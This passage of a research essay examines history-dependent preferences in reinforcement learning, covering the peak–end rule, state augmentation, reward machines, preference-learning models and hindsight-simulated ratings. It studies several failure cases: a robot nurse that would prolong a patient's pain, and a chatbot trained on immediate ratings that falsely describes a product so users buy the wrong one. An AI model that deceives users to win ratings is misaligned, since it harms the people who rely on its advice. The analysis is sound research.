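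|---|---|---|
| Peak–end rule | Pains of (−4, −4) are better than (−7, −2), but worse after a first step at −8 | Fifth axiom |
| Habit | 2 units then 6 are better than 4 then 4, but worse after a day of 4 | Fifth axiom |
| Connections between events | A lottery win is better than an election victory, but worse after ten years of campaigning | Fifth axiom |
| Dread that depends on beliefs | Declining a test is better when the result is uncertain, though the test makes no difference to someone who is certain | Independence |
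| Following only preferences that all of a person's selves share | Neither adopting nor staying childless is better, and they are not equally good | Completeness |
| Attraction effect | The valley hut is better until the annex opens | There is no single ranking |

Under the peak–end rule, for example, the first two histories score −4 and −4.5. If both begin with an added pain of −8, they score −6 and −5, so their ranking reverses. Someone who maximises the expected value of this score satisfies the first four axioms, so whether a Markov reward can represent her preferences depends only on the fifth.

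Dread causes a different problem because it makes the value of each history depend on how likely the person thought the alternative was. If a woman knows she has an untreatable illness, her dread is 10 with or without a test. If she knows she is well, it is 0 either way. Independence implies that she should be indifferent to the test when her chance of illness is one half. But her dread is 2.5 if she declines it and 5 on average if she takes it.

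Completeness also restricts which preferences a reward function can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that can be compared with one another. If a person finds justice and mercy incomparable, no such reward function can represent her preferences, even if she never contradicts herself.

To the objection that psychologists, Kahneman among them, have shown people to be irrational, Bowling and colleagues reply that what people do in pursuit of a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This is a fair reply about the students who misranked film clips for a task whose aim they had accepted. But it doesn't address someone who, having thought about it, wants her treats spread out or her struggles rewarded, because the apparent irrationality is then part of her goal.

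### A supper that depends on yesterday's

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot cooks either fish or pasta on Monday and Tuesday, and the family doesn't mind the order as long as it doesn't eat the same dish twice. If the robot's state on Tuesday doesn't include what it cooked on Monday, no Markov reward can express this preference. Pasta would have to earn more than fish on Tuesday if the robot cooked fish on Monday, and less if it cooked pasta, but the reward can depend only on the day and the dish.

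The designer could instead reward only one good plan, with 1 point for fish on Monday and 1 for pasta on Tuesday. The robot then does what the family wants, as long as nothing goes wrong. But if the shop has no fish on Monday, the robot makes pasta on both days, because on Tuesday pasta earns a point and fish earns none. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can make any single fixed policy optimal, provided the policy chooses one definite action in each state. They also require the reward to rank the other policies correctly, because a system in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one.

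Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no Markov reward. A smaller share of tasks had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. Their algorithm quickly finds a suitable reward for a task in any finite environment, or establishes that none exists.

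Attitudes to risk can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a woman adds up her pleasures but values the total at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less. She prefers a certain 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing, with expected values of 2.24 and 1.66. If she already has 20 units, she prefers the gamble, by 5.02 to 5.00. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories identically must have returns that differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Taking the square root of a return changes it in more than these two ways, so no Markov reward can have that square root as its return.

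### Adding the past to the state

The only other fact the robot needs to cook well on Tuesday is what it made on Monday. If the state includes Monday's dish, a reward of 1 for making a different one fully expresses the family's preference. Adding a record of the past to the state is called state augmentation.

Bowling and colleagues give a recipe that works whenever the first four axioms hold. Let the reward for each new step be the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far:

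reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The changes in utility add up to the final utility because the intermediate values cancel. But this reward may depend on the entire history h.

The peak–end rule requires the system to store much less information. Suppose a patient's pain levels are −8, −8 and −4, and the patient rates a procedure by averaging its worst and latest moments. The system stores those two values and gives a reward equal to each change in the rating. At the third moment the rating rises from −8 to −6, so the reward is +2.

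| Pain at this step | Worst so far | Latest | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| −4 | −8 | −4 | −6 | +2 |

The rewards add up to −6, the peak–end verdict. The second step hurts as much as the first but earns 0, and the third is painful but earns +2. These numbers would be absurd as measurements of how the patient feels. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself and acquires one only through the preferences it helps to express. Here the rewards express a preference about verdicts, and a robot nurse that followed this preference would have a reason to prolong the procedure at −4 instead of stopping after the second step. It would also be indifferent between one extra step at −4 and a hundred, because the augmentation reproduces duration neglect exactly.

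With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the three rewards add up to −8 + 0 + 1.62 = −6.38 instead of the verdict of −6. The designer can correct this by dividing each reward by the discount that will apply to it, so the last one becomes 2/0.81, or about 2.47. The system then has to record the number of steps as well.

Other preferences require different records. The apple example needs only a clock. Habit requires yesterday's consumption or a running average, and the woman who takes square roots needs her total so far. Abel and Ho mention recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that gives an agent this kind of running total so that it can pursue goals like keeping a total within a certain range.

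Someone who judges an experience by its best moment needs to know her best moment so far to choose what to do next, as *To the Max* (2024) explains. She might have to choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 8 or 0. If nothing good has happened yet, the certain 5 is better, because the gamble averages 4. If she has already had a moment at 6, the gamble is better, because it leaves her with a maximum of 8 or 6, which averages 7, while the certain 5 leaves her maximum at 6.

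Who keeps the record can also matter. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations and rewards that an outside designer supplies. The man who would rather have no memory of his grandfather than a false one has a preference that a record of his own feelings can't express. But an observer who knew what happened could record it and give the invented memory a lower reward.

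### How much a system has to remember

A complete record soon becomes unmanageable. With 10 possible states at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, far more than any system could try. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. The peak–end record holds only the worst pain and the latest pain. With 10 levels of pain, it has just 55 possible values, because the latest pain can never exceed the worst.

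*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general method for turning objectives that are not sums into ordinary rewards on an augmented state, which includes some memory of the history. It also gives a condition under which this memory stays the same size as the history grows. An average meets the condition because the agent only has to store a running total and a count. A robot cooking for a family that never wants the same dish twice in a year needs more memory. It has to track which recipes it has used, and if it knows 30, there are more than a billion possible sets.

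A planner also needs memory when goals have different discount rates. If a woman discounts enjoyment by a factor of 0.9 a month and health by 0.99, then after ten months enjoyment has 0.35 of its original weight and health has 0.90. A planner that didn't track how much time had passed would return to the original weights every month and keep abandoning its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that storing one extra number for each goal is enough to prevent this.

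In these examples, somebody guessed which facts to record. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the record from the person's preferences. Two histories can share an entry if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step is added to both histories. Haskell proves that, under certain axioms, grouping histories this way gives the smallest record that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

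The test can show that a system needs to remember less than one might guess. Suppose a medical procedure has a fixed number of steps and one is still to come. Under the peak–end rule, the histories (−8, −3) and (−3, −8) are then equivalent, because the next pain will replace the latest one and only the worst pain so far matters. The system needs to remember only that number if the whole reward is given at the end. If the doctor can stop at any moment, the latest pain might be the last, so the system needs to remember both the worst pain and the latest.

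Haskell's axioms limit the scope of this result. One requires a person always to agree with her later self once she knows what has happened, which excludes the woman who keeps postponing her kiss and the one who cancels her holiday. Haskell also notes that behaviour may not show whether a remembered fact affects someone's beliefs or her tastes. A walker who packs a raincoat after a wet week may expect more rain or may have come to hate getting wet.

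### Reward machines

A designer can also represent the memory as a finite state machine, a list of situations with rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach rewards to the moves. The mother who wants to be fair with her treats needs three situations: neither child is ahead, her son is ahead, or her daughter is ahead. When neither is ahead, a treat for either child earns a reward of 1. When her son is ahead, only a treat for her daughter earns 1, and it returns the machine to the first situation.

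Because the agent can inspect the machine, it can learn from one event what the same event would have earned in every other situation. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that this kind of structure lets agents learn from less experience. Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, but their memory is finite. The mother's machine works if no child gets more than one treat ahead. If relatives also hand out treats and she wants to even out any difference, however large, she needs a counter with no upper limit, which a finite machine can't have.

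### Replacing the sum

A designer can also keep the same rewards but combine them differently, instead of adding to the state. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the discounted sum with a maximum, minimum, average, range or variance. Their method works backwards from the last step. For an average, the system keeps the sum and count of the rewards from later steps, updates both with the current step's reward, and finally divides the sum by the count.

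The peak–end rule fits the same pattern, though it isn't among their examples. Working backwards through −8, −8 and −4, the system tracks the worst and final values as a pair, which is (−4, −4), then (−8, −4), then (−8, −4) again. It averages the last pair to get −6. It can therefore evaluate any fixed plan without recording the past.

Finding the best plan is harder, because working backwards means choosing the best ending before knowing what came first. This is safe for the maximum when outcomes are certain, since a higher maximum later never makes the whole history worse. It can fail for the peak–end rule. An ending of (−4, −4) is better than (−7, −2) by itself but worse after a pain of −8, so a system that commits to the first ending will sometimes be wrong. Chance causes problems even for the maximum, as in the gamble between 8 and 0. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of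 averaging over chance and combining rewards can change the answer, and they leave a full investigation to later work. Replacing the sum therefore avoids the need for memory only when the past cannot change which ending is best.

Their experiments also show how much the choice of rule affects behaviour. In a simulated moon landing, an agent that maximised its best single reward fired its engines aggressively and tended to land hard. One that maximised its worst reward descended cautiously. One that maximised the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the attempt ended, because the large reward for landing or penalty for crashing would have raised the variance. In an investment task, their method achieved a higher ratio of return to risk (1.12) than the approach in *Tackling Decision Processes* (0.48). But each method was run only five times, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79,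 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a list of Markov rewards can always pick out a chosen set of deterministic policies. The family could count fish suppers and pasta suppers separately and accept only plans with one of each. This works if the robot's plan involves no randomness. If the robot may toss a coin to choose between two nights of fish and two nights of pasta, its plan averages one of each, but the family always eats the same supper twice.

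### Deciding which facts may count

Some preferences concern things that never happen, which even a perfect record of events leaves out. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. A guardian who wants a girl to stay at school so that other lives remain open to her has a similar aim. If two women live identical lives in the same village, but only one of them could have left, any reward based only on what happened to them must be the same for both.

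A designer who fully understands the environment can solve the problem by listing the states from which return is possible. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless what is possible makes no real difference to the task. They regard such lists as contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, because writing one requires detailed knowledge of the environment in advance. But the list just adds information to the description of the state, and a designer who adds enough information can express almost any preference as a reward.

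John Broome argues similarly that any preferences can satisfy the axioms of rational choice if we describe the outcomes finely enough. As with "the last apple", the mother's changing preference becomes consistent if one outcome is "daughter gets a treat after her brother had one yesterday". The same method would make someone's preferences consistent even if they changed with the colour of the front door. We therefore learn nothing about what a person values from showing that some reward fits her choices until we decide which facts about the past the description may include.

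Daniel Dewey's early account of value learning, from 2011, defined utility over an agent's whole history of interaction with its environment, instead of over single steps. This framework is general enough to cover habits, promises, true memories and well-earned victories, and equally duration neglect and the colour of the door. Without restrictions on the utility function, a learner could fit whatever it had observed but would have no basis for predicting what the person would want after a new history.

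Restricting the record makes learning possible, but it also rules out some views about welfare. A designer who records only the worst and latest pain can still make duration count, for example by adding the pain of each step to the change in the verdict. But a steady pain leaves both recorded numbers unchanged, so every hour of it after the first must earn the same reward. This rules out the view that the tenth hour is worse than the second because the pain has already lasted longer. Recording the number of hours as well would allow for that view, but it would give the learner more to estimate, and the person's own ratings may be poor evidence if she neglects duration when she remembers.

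## Learning rewards from people who do not judge by sums

A designer who knows that a patient judges an experience by its worst and latest pain can store those two numbers and write the rewards by hand. Designers usually don't know this in advance, so the system has to infer the rewards from the patient's comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that she compares sums of rewards.

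### Fitting a sum to a peak–end judge

Suppose a patient judges procedures by the peak–end rule, and a learner sees only her choices and the pain at each step. She rates (−8, −8, −4) at −6 and (−8, −8) at −8. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these ratings in place of returns, she picks the longer procedure 88 per cent of the time.

The learner fits one reward to a step at −8 and another to a step at −4. The severe steps appear in both procedures and cancel, so only the reward for the mild step can account for her choices. Only a reward of +2 gives the right percentage. The learner therefore treats mild pain as good, and a robot nurse trained on this reward would never end a procedure while it could keep her at −4. Fifty extra steps would add 100 to its total reward, although the patient would still rate the procedure at −6.

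More comparisons can shrink this error without removing it. She is indifferent between ending with one mild step and ending with fifty. If the learner's data include that comparison as often as the original one, the best-fitting reward for a mild step falls to about 0.0006. This is above zero, so the nurse still gains by continuing.

The mistake depends on comparing episodes of different lengths. The usual formula, as written in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), allows this because each history contributes one reward per step. If the shorter procedure included a painless third step, it would become (−8, −8, 0), and the patient would rate it at −4 and prefer it to the longer one. But she would have to think of the painless time as part of the episode, which most people in the cold-water experiment apparently did not.

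Comparing episodes of equal length creates a different problem, because the choices reveal only the difference between rewards. The patient prefers (−8, −4) to (−8, −8), again scoring them −6 and −8, so the learner infers that a mild step is worth 2 more than a severe one. Rewards of −1 for mild pain and −3 for severe pain fit her choices perfectly, but so do +1 and −1. The nurse stops as soon as it can if mild pain earns −1, but goes on for ever if it earns +1.

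Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but can change the best plan when the system can affect how long a task lasts. For example, a robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal will hurry, but adding two points to every step gives it a reason to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason developers often give every task a fixed length. In their own simulated tasks of variable length, a learner that assumed people judge clips by summed reward performed catastrophically badly until they added a stopgap correction.

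Some choices do not fit any such rewards. The patient rates (−8, −4) at −6 and (−4, −8) at −8, so she picks the procedure with the milder ending 88 per cent of the time. Both procedures contain the same two steps, so their sums are equal whatever the rewards are, and the model predicts an even split. However often she repeats these choices, they have no effect on what the system learns, and it can only treat her consistency as noise. Discounting makes the fit worse. With γ = 0.9 and the pain readings as rewards, the two procedures score −11.6 and −11.2, so the model predicts that she will prefer the one that ends badly.

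A learner could fit this pair by giving later steps more weight, but that would not capture the influence of the peak. The patient prefers (−4, −4) to (−7, −2) after a painless first step, but reverses that preference after a first step at −8. No set of weights for the three positions can produce both preferences, because the two options in each comparison share the same first step. These patients are invented, but Moon and colleagues cite research in which a peak–end bias strongly influenced the labels people gave in retrospect.

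### Judging a clip by what comes before and after

People who train robots usually compare short clips, which leave out what happens next. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only event in either clip with a negative reward, so a judge who added up rewards would prefer the car that is about to crash.

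Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most that a perfect driver could still earn from a given position. Say a safe position is worth 0, a position just before an unavoidable crash is worth −50, and the scrape costs 5. The car heading for the wall has a regret of 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The car that escapes started from a position worth −5, because even a perfect driver would have scraped the wall, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The probability of preferring one clip to another is then the logistic function of the difference in regret, as it is for returns in the Bradley–Terry model.

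To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more.

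They measured each model's fit by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing would score 0.69. The return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the typical choice a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent respectively. The regret model describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers used the comparisons to train a driver, both models always produced near-optimal driving from 181 or more comparisons. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often.

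The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that a learner given unlimited comparisons based on regret can recover the best plans, even without knowing the discount factor. Comparisons based on returns may not be enough. Suppose a gamble wins $11 or loses $10 with equal chances, and the alternative pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were $9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is $11 or $9, so a learner cannot tell from her choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of the gamble when the prize is $11, even if the gamble loses, and a clip of the safe option when the prize is $9.

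*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to chatbots that reason in several steps. It argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it is likely to lead and by how it compares with the best alternative.

The regret model does not help with the peak–end patient, because it still assumes that the value of a complete history is a sum. When two histories start in the same place, finish for good and involve no chance, it gives the same predictions as the return model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on a similar equivalence, and uses whole histories with the same start and end to avoid choosing between the models. The patient's procedures meet all three conditions, so a learner that assumed regret would still give mild pain a reward of +2 and predict an even split between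 (−8, −4) and (−4, −8).

The van experiment could not have revealed such a patient anyway, because its participants learned a reward that was a sum of dollars and then tried to apply it. Their answers show how people turn a known additive goal into comparisons, but do not show whether their own goals are additive.

### Teaching people to judge by a formula

A developer could try to make people's choices fit the preference model, rather than fitting the model to the people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people the return or regret of each clip, trained others to calculate one of these figures, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly closer to the intended model than a control group's.

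| Method | People per group | Towards return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Compared with the control group, who were asked "Which path do you prefer?", people asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" leaned more towards return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved them significantly towards a different model from the one the researchers intended.

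The groups were small. People trained to judge by return followed the return model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward with the return model. They also suspect that training in regret failed to carry over to the new game because the calculations tired people out. Untrained people in that game already followed the regret model more closely than the trained group followed the return model.

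The researchers stress that they changed how people expressed their goals, not the goals themselves. That claim is reasonable for a game whose goal they had supplied, but nobody can check it in the same way with a patient. Training her to add up pain would make her answers fit the Bradley–Terry model, and if she had forgotten how long a procedure lasted, it would also make them more accurate. But if she cares about a gentle ending, the training would remove that concern from the data without anyone noticing.

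### Learning rewards with a memory

A learner can instead drop the assumption that each step earns a reward independently of the past. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give the judge a hidden state h, a record that changes as she watches:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

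G is the score she gives the whole history, s and a are the state and action at each step, and δ is the rule for updating the record. This is state augmentation, except that the system learns both what to record and how to reward it. Early and colleagues use an LSTM, a neural network that carries a set of numbers from each step to the next.

They tested it on five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state shows only the agent's position. A network without memory had an average squared error of 7.76 when it predicted the scores of whole histories. The best all-round version with memory had an error of 0.39. Agents trained on its rewards performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and the true hidden state, and did better on two tasks. But a program supplied all the scores, and the researchers knew that two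 numbers could record everything relevant. People's scores would be noisier, and nobody would know how much memory a network needed to predict them.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on comparisons made by real people, using the type of neural network behind most chatbots. The model gives each step of a clip a reward r̂ₜ that can depend on everything before that step, and a weight wₜ that can depend on the whole clip. The clip's score is Σwₜr̂ₜ. The table compares this model with two others trained on the same human comparisons, and with the reward that came with each task. The figures are average scores over eight runs, and higher is better.

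| Tasks | Task's own reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and too small to mean much for the robot arm. Memory alone does not explain the advantage, since the LSTM barely improved on the memoryless model in the mazes and did worse with the arm. The tasks had ordinary goals, such as getting through a maze, so the results are good evidence that a more flexible model of human judgement can recover such goals from people's comparisons, but much weaker evidence that the goals themselves depended on history.

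Kim and colleagues train an agent on the rewards r̂ and leave out the weights. Their model can fit the peak–end patient's verdicts by using her pain readings as rewards and giving half the weight to the worst step and half to the last. But an agent that only adds up the readings scores the longer procedure at −20 and the shorter at −16, so it stops early. Leaving out the weights treats her emphasis on the peak and the end as part of how she judges rather than what she wants.

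Even this result is fragile. The weights in a clip always add up to 1, so adding 10 to every reward raises every clip's score by 10 and changes no comparison, even between clips of different lengths. The new rewards therefore fit the comparisons just as well, but they give the agent +6 for each step of mild pain, so it will prolong the procedure.

### Flaw in judgement or part of the goal

Early and colleagues note that dependence on the past may come from biases such as the peak-end rule or from reasonable preferences that the state does not capture. A learner with a memory can reproduce either, so a closer fit does not show which one it has learned. A learner that reproduces the patient's judgments perfectly will also ignore how long her pain lasted.

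Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how deep this problem goes in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The patient's choices, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

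| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Less total pain | She mistakes the peak–end verdict for the total |
| A better peak–end verdict | She chooses correctly |
| More total pain | She aims for less of it, and mistakes the peak–end verdict for the total |
| Nothing | She follows the peak–end rule for no reason |

Seeing more of her behaviour would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. They argue that choosing the simplest description fails too. Any description has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The description "she values nothing and just does this" is barely more complex than that minimum, while a realistic account of her values and mistakes is much more complex. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the third row, hardly changes the complexity.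 Part of this argument is informal and depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. For example, nobody would seriously suggest that the patient wants more pain or wants nothing. But these shared assumptions do not settle the dispute between the first two rows.

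The theorem also explains why the tests described earlier, such as showing people a record of their pain, cannot by themselves show whether a preference is a mistake. If the patient switches to the shorter procedure after seeing the record, she may have corrected a mistake, or the record may have distracted her from an ending she cares about. Her switch is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people judge better when they can see the whole episode. That assumption is plausible, but we did not learn it from her choices.

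Explaining where the peak–end pattern comes from would also not settle whether it is an error. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports that some deep reinforcement-learning systems overvalue peaks because of how they assign credit to earlier steps, and that methods that adjust for the variability of the learning signal avoid this. It suggests that the human peak–end rule may have a similar origin. If so, that would be some reason to suspect an error. But the evidence comes from artificial systems, and a person could still endorse a concern that began as a side effect of how she learns.

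### What would narrow the possibilities

Programs can learn more about people's preferences if they start with assumptions about which errors people are likely to make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation together. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, they take a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A program that treats all errors as random infers that they prefer doughnuts. Their program infers a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café, because the detour could be a way to avoid temptation.

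Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them (margin of error 7 points) also inferred a preference for the café. This agreement is encouraging but close to an even split. In another experiment, people who saw only one trip offered several explanations, including that the diner didn't know a shop was closed. The program captured this range of explanations, but a few actions were often not enough to choose between them. Other people's guesses are also a doubtful standard of accuracy, since nobody in these experiments knew what the imaginary diner wanted.

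As with the detour, the patient's precautions can help show whether her choice reflects a mistake or a real preference. If she keeps a pain diary and insists on reading it before she chooses, she probably wants to avoid errors of memory. If she never opens it, or reads it and still asks for the gentler ending, the case that she really prefers that ending is stronger. This again assumes that people take precautions against their mistakes more often than against their values.

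Asking different questions could also help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of comparisons, each under a different model, because together they contain more information than any one set. A doctor could ask the patient which procedure involved more pain altogether, which had the better ending and which she would rather repeat. If she says that the longer procedure involved less pain altogether, she is wrong about the total. If she gets the total right and would still rather repeat the longer one, that error can't explain her choice.

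A reward model can also learn from people's reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips and label why they preferred one, and the model learns to predict both the choice and the reason. One motive the paper gives is that plain comparisons are ambiguous, since they show which clip a person prefers but not the reward for each step. Two people might choose the same clip, one because "it ended gently" and the other because "it hurt less overall", and these reasons would point to different rewards. However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and a designer's list of labels may leave out the right one.

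A designer could build in some simple assumptions directly, such as that no pain ever earns a positive reward. The best fit to the patient's choice between (−8, −8, −4) and (−8, −8) would then give mild pain a reward of 0, and the nurse would no longer gain by prolonging it. Bewley and colleagues require all their estimated returns to have the same sign. They do this to make training and interpretation easier, but the choice of sign can determine whether the machine tries to end the pain. If every return must be zero or below, their method also gives mild pain a reward of 0 in this example. If every return must be zero or above, it gives a positive reward even to severe pain.

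When the evidence doesn't settle what the patient cares about, the nurse can weigh both possibilities by their probability. Let p be the probability that she cares about her peak–end verdict, and 1 − p the probability that she cares about total pain. After two steps at −8, an extra step at −4 improves the verdict by 2 but adds 4 to the total pain. If a point of verdict matters as much as a point of pain, the extra step is worthwhile only when 2p is greater than 4(1 − p), or p is above two thirds. That threshold depends on how the two scales compare, which her choices may not reveal. A second step at −4 would add another 4 to the total pain without improving the verdict, so the nurse should stop after the first unless it is certain that total pain doesn't matter to her.

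## Later judgements as a training signal, and systems that influence them

When a patient's choices leave her preferences unclear, a nurse can ask her again once she knows how things turned out. Chatbot developers rarely wait that long. They usually have people rate an answer straight after reading it, when they can only guess what will happen if they follow the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people's guesses too optimistic.

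### Rating advice after the outcome

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation postpones the rating of a chatbot's advice until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so a language model simulates what a user does with the advice and what happens next. A chatbot that describes a product falsely can still persuade a customer to buy the wrong one, but the outcome depends on the product itself, so the false description can't make the purchase turn out well.

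In one test case, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. She can't see the details, but the chatbot can. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 with no resolution specified, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as an 8K television, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

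Liang and colleagues score each purchase by what they call its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 0.77.

They ran the experiment in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. A large language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory, producing 11,000 comparisons for each setting. They then used the comparisons to train smaller models. The table shows the shopping results for one of these models, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

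| Training signal | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. Training with simulated outcomes raised true utility above zero, even when the simulator was the small model itself. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses. Training on shopping alone also affected the models' accuracy on unrelated tests of hallucination (making up facts). One model averaged 44 per cent before training, 43 per cent after training on immediate ratings and 50 per cent after training with simulated outcomes.

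Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with the help of one chatbot or the other. They rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Finally, all the participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
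| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot over the other. The later ratings differ by more than a point. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal bad advice when users can't check it themselves.

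The study is weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because the purchases were imaginary, there were only ten scenarios, and the participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. The judges during training were also language models. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model's preference always matched the majority of 30 people, but ten cases are too few to rule out occasional disagreement.

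### What a later rating leaves uncorrected

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as a discounted sum of rewards. Their method therefore corrects poor foresight but keeps the additive model. They prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the part of the future she hasn't seen can change the difference between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

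With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if she sees none of the later steps and about 0.4 if she sees 30. Enough hindsight can therefore bring her choices as close as the designer likes to those of someone who sees the whole future. But the proof assumes that she compares discounted sums, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A patient who judges by the peak–end rule will still prefer the longer procedure after seeing both in full. The shopping experiments can't show whether this matters, because they give each purchase a single score, which leaves nothing to add up over time.

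Asking later also helps only if the person knows more by then. The shoppers learned a decisive fact a few minutes after their first rating. A colonoscopy patient learns nothing more about how much the procedure hurt, and her memory of it may get worse. It is probably best to ask her about the pain during the procedure, and to wait for the results before asking whether the procedure was worth having.

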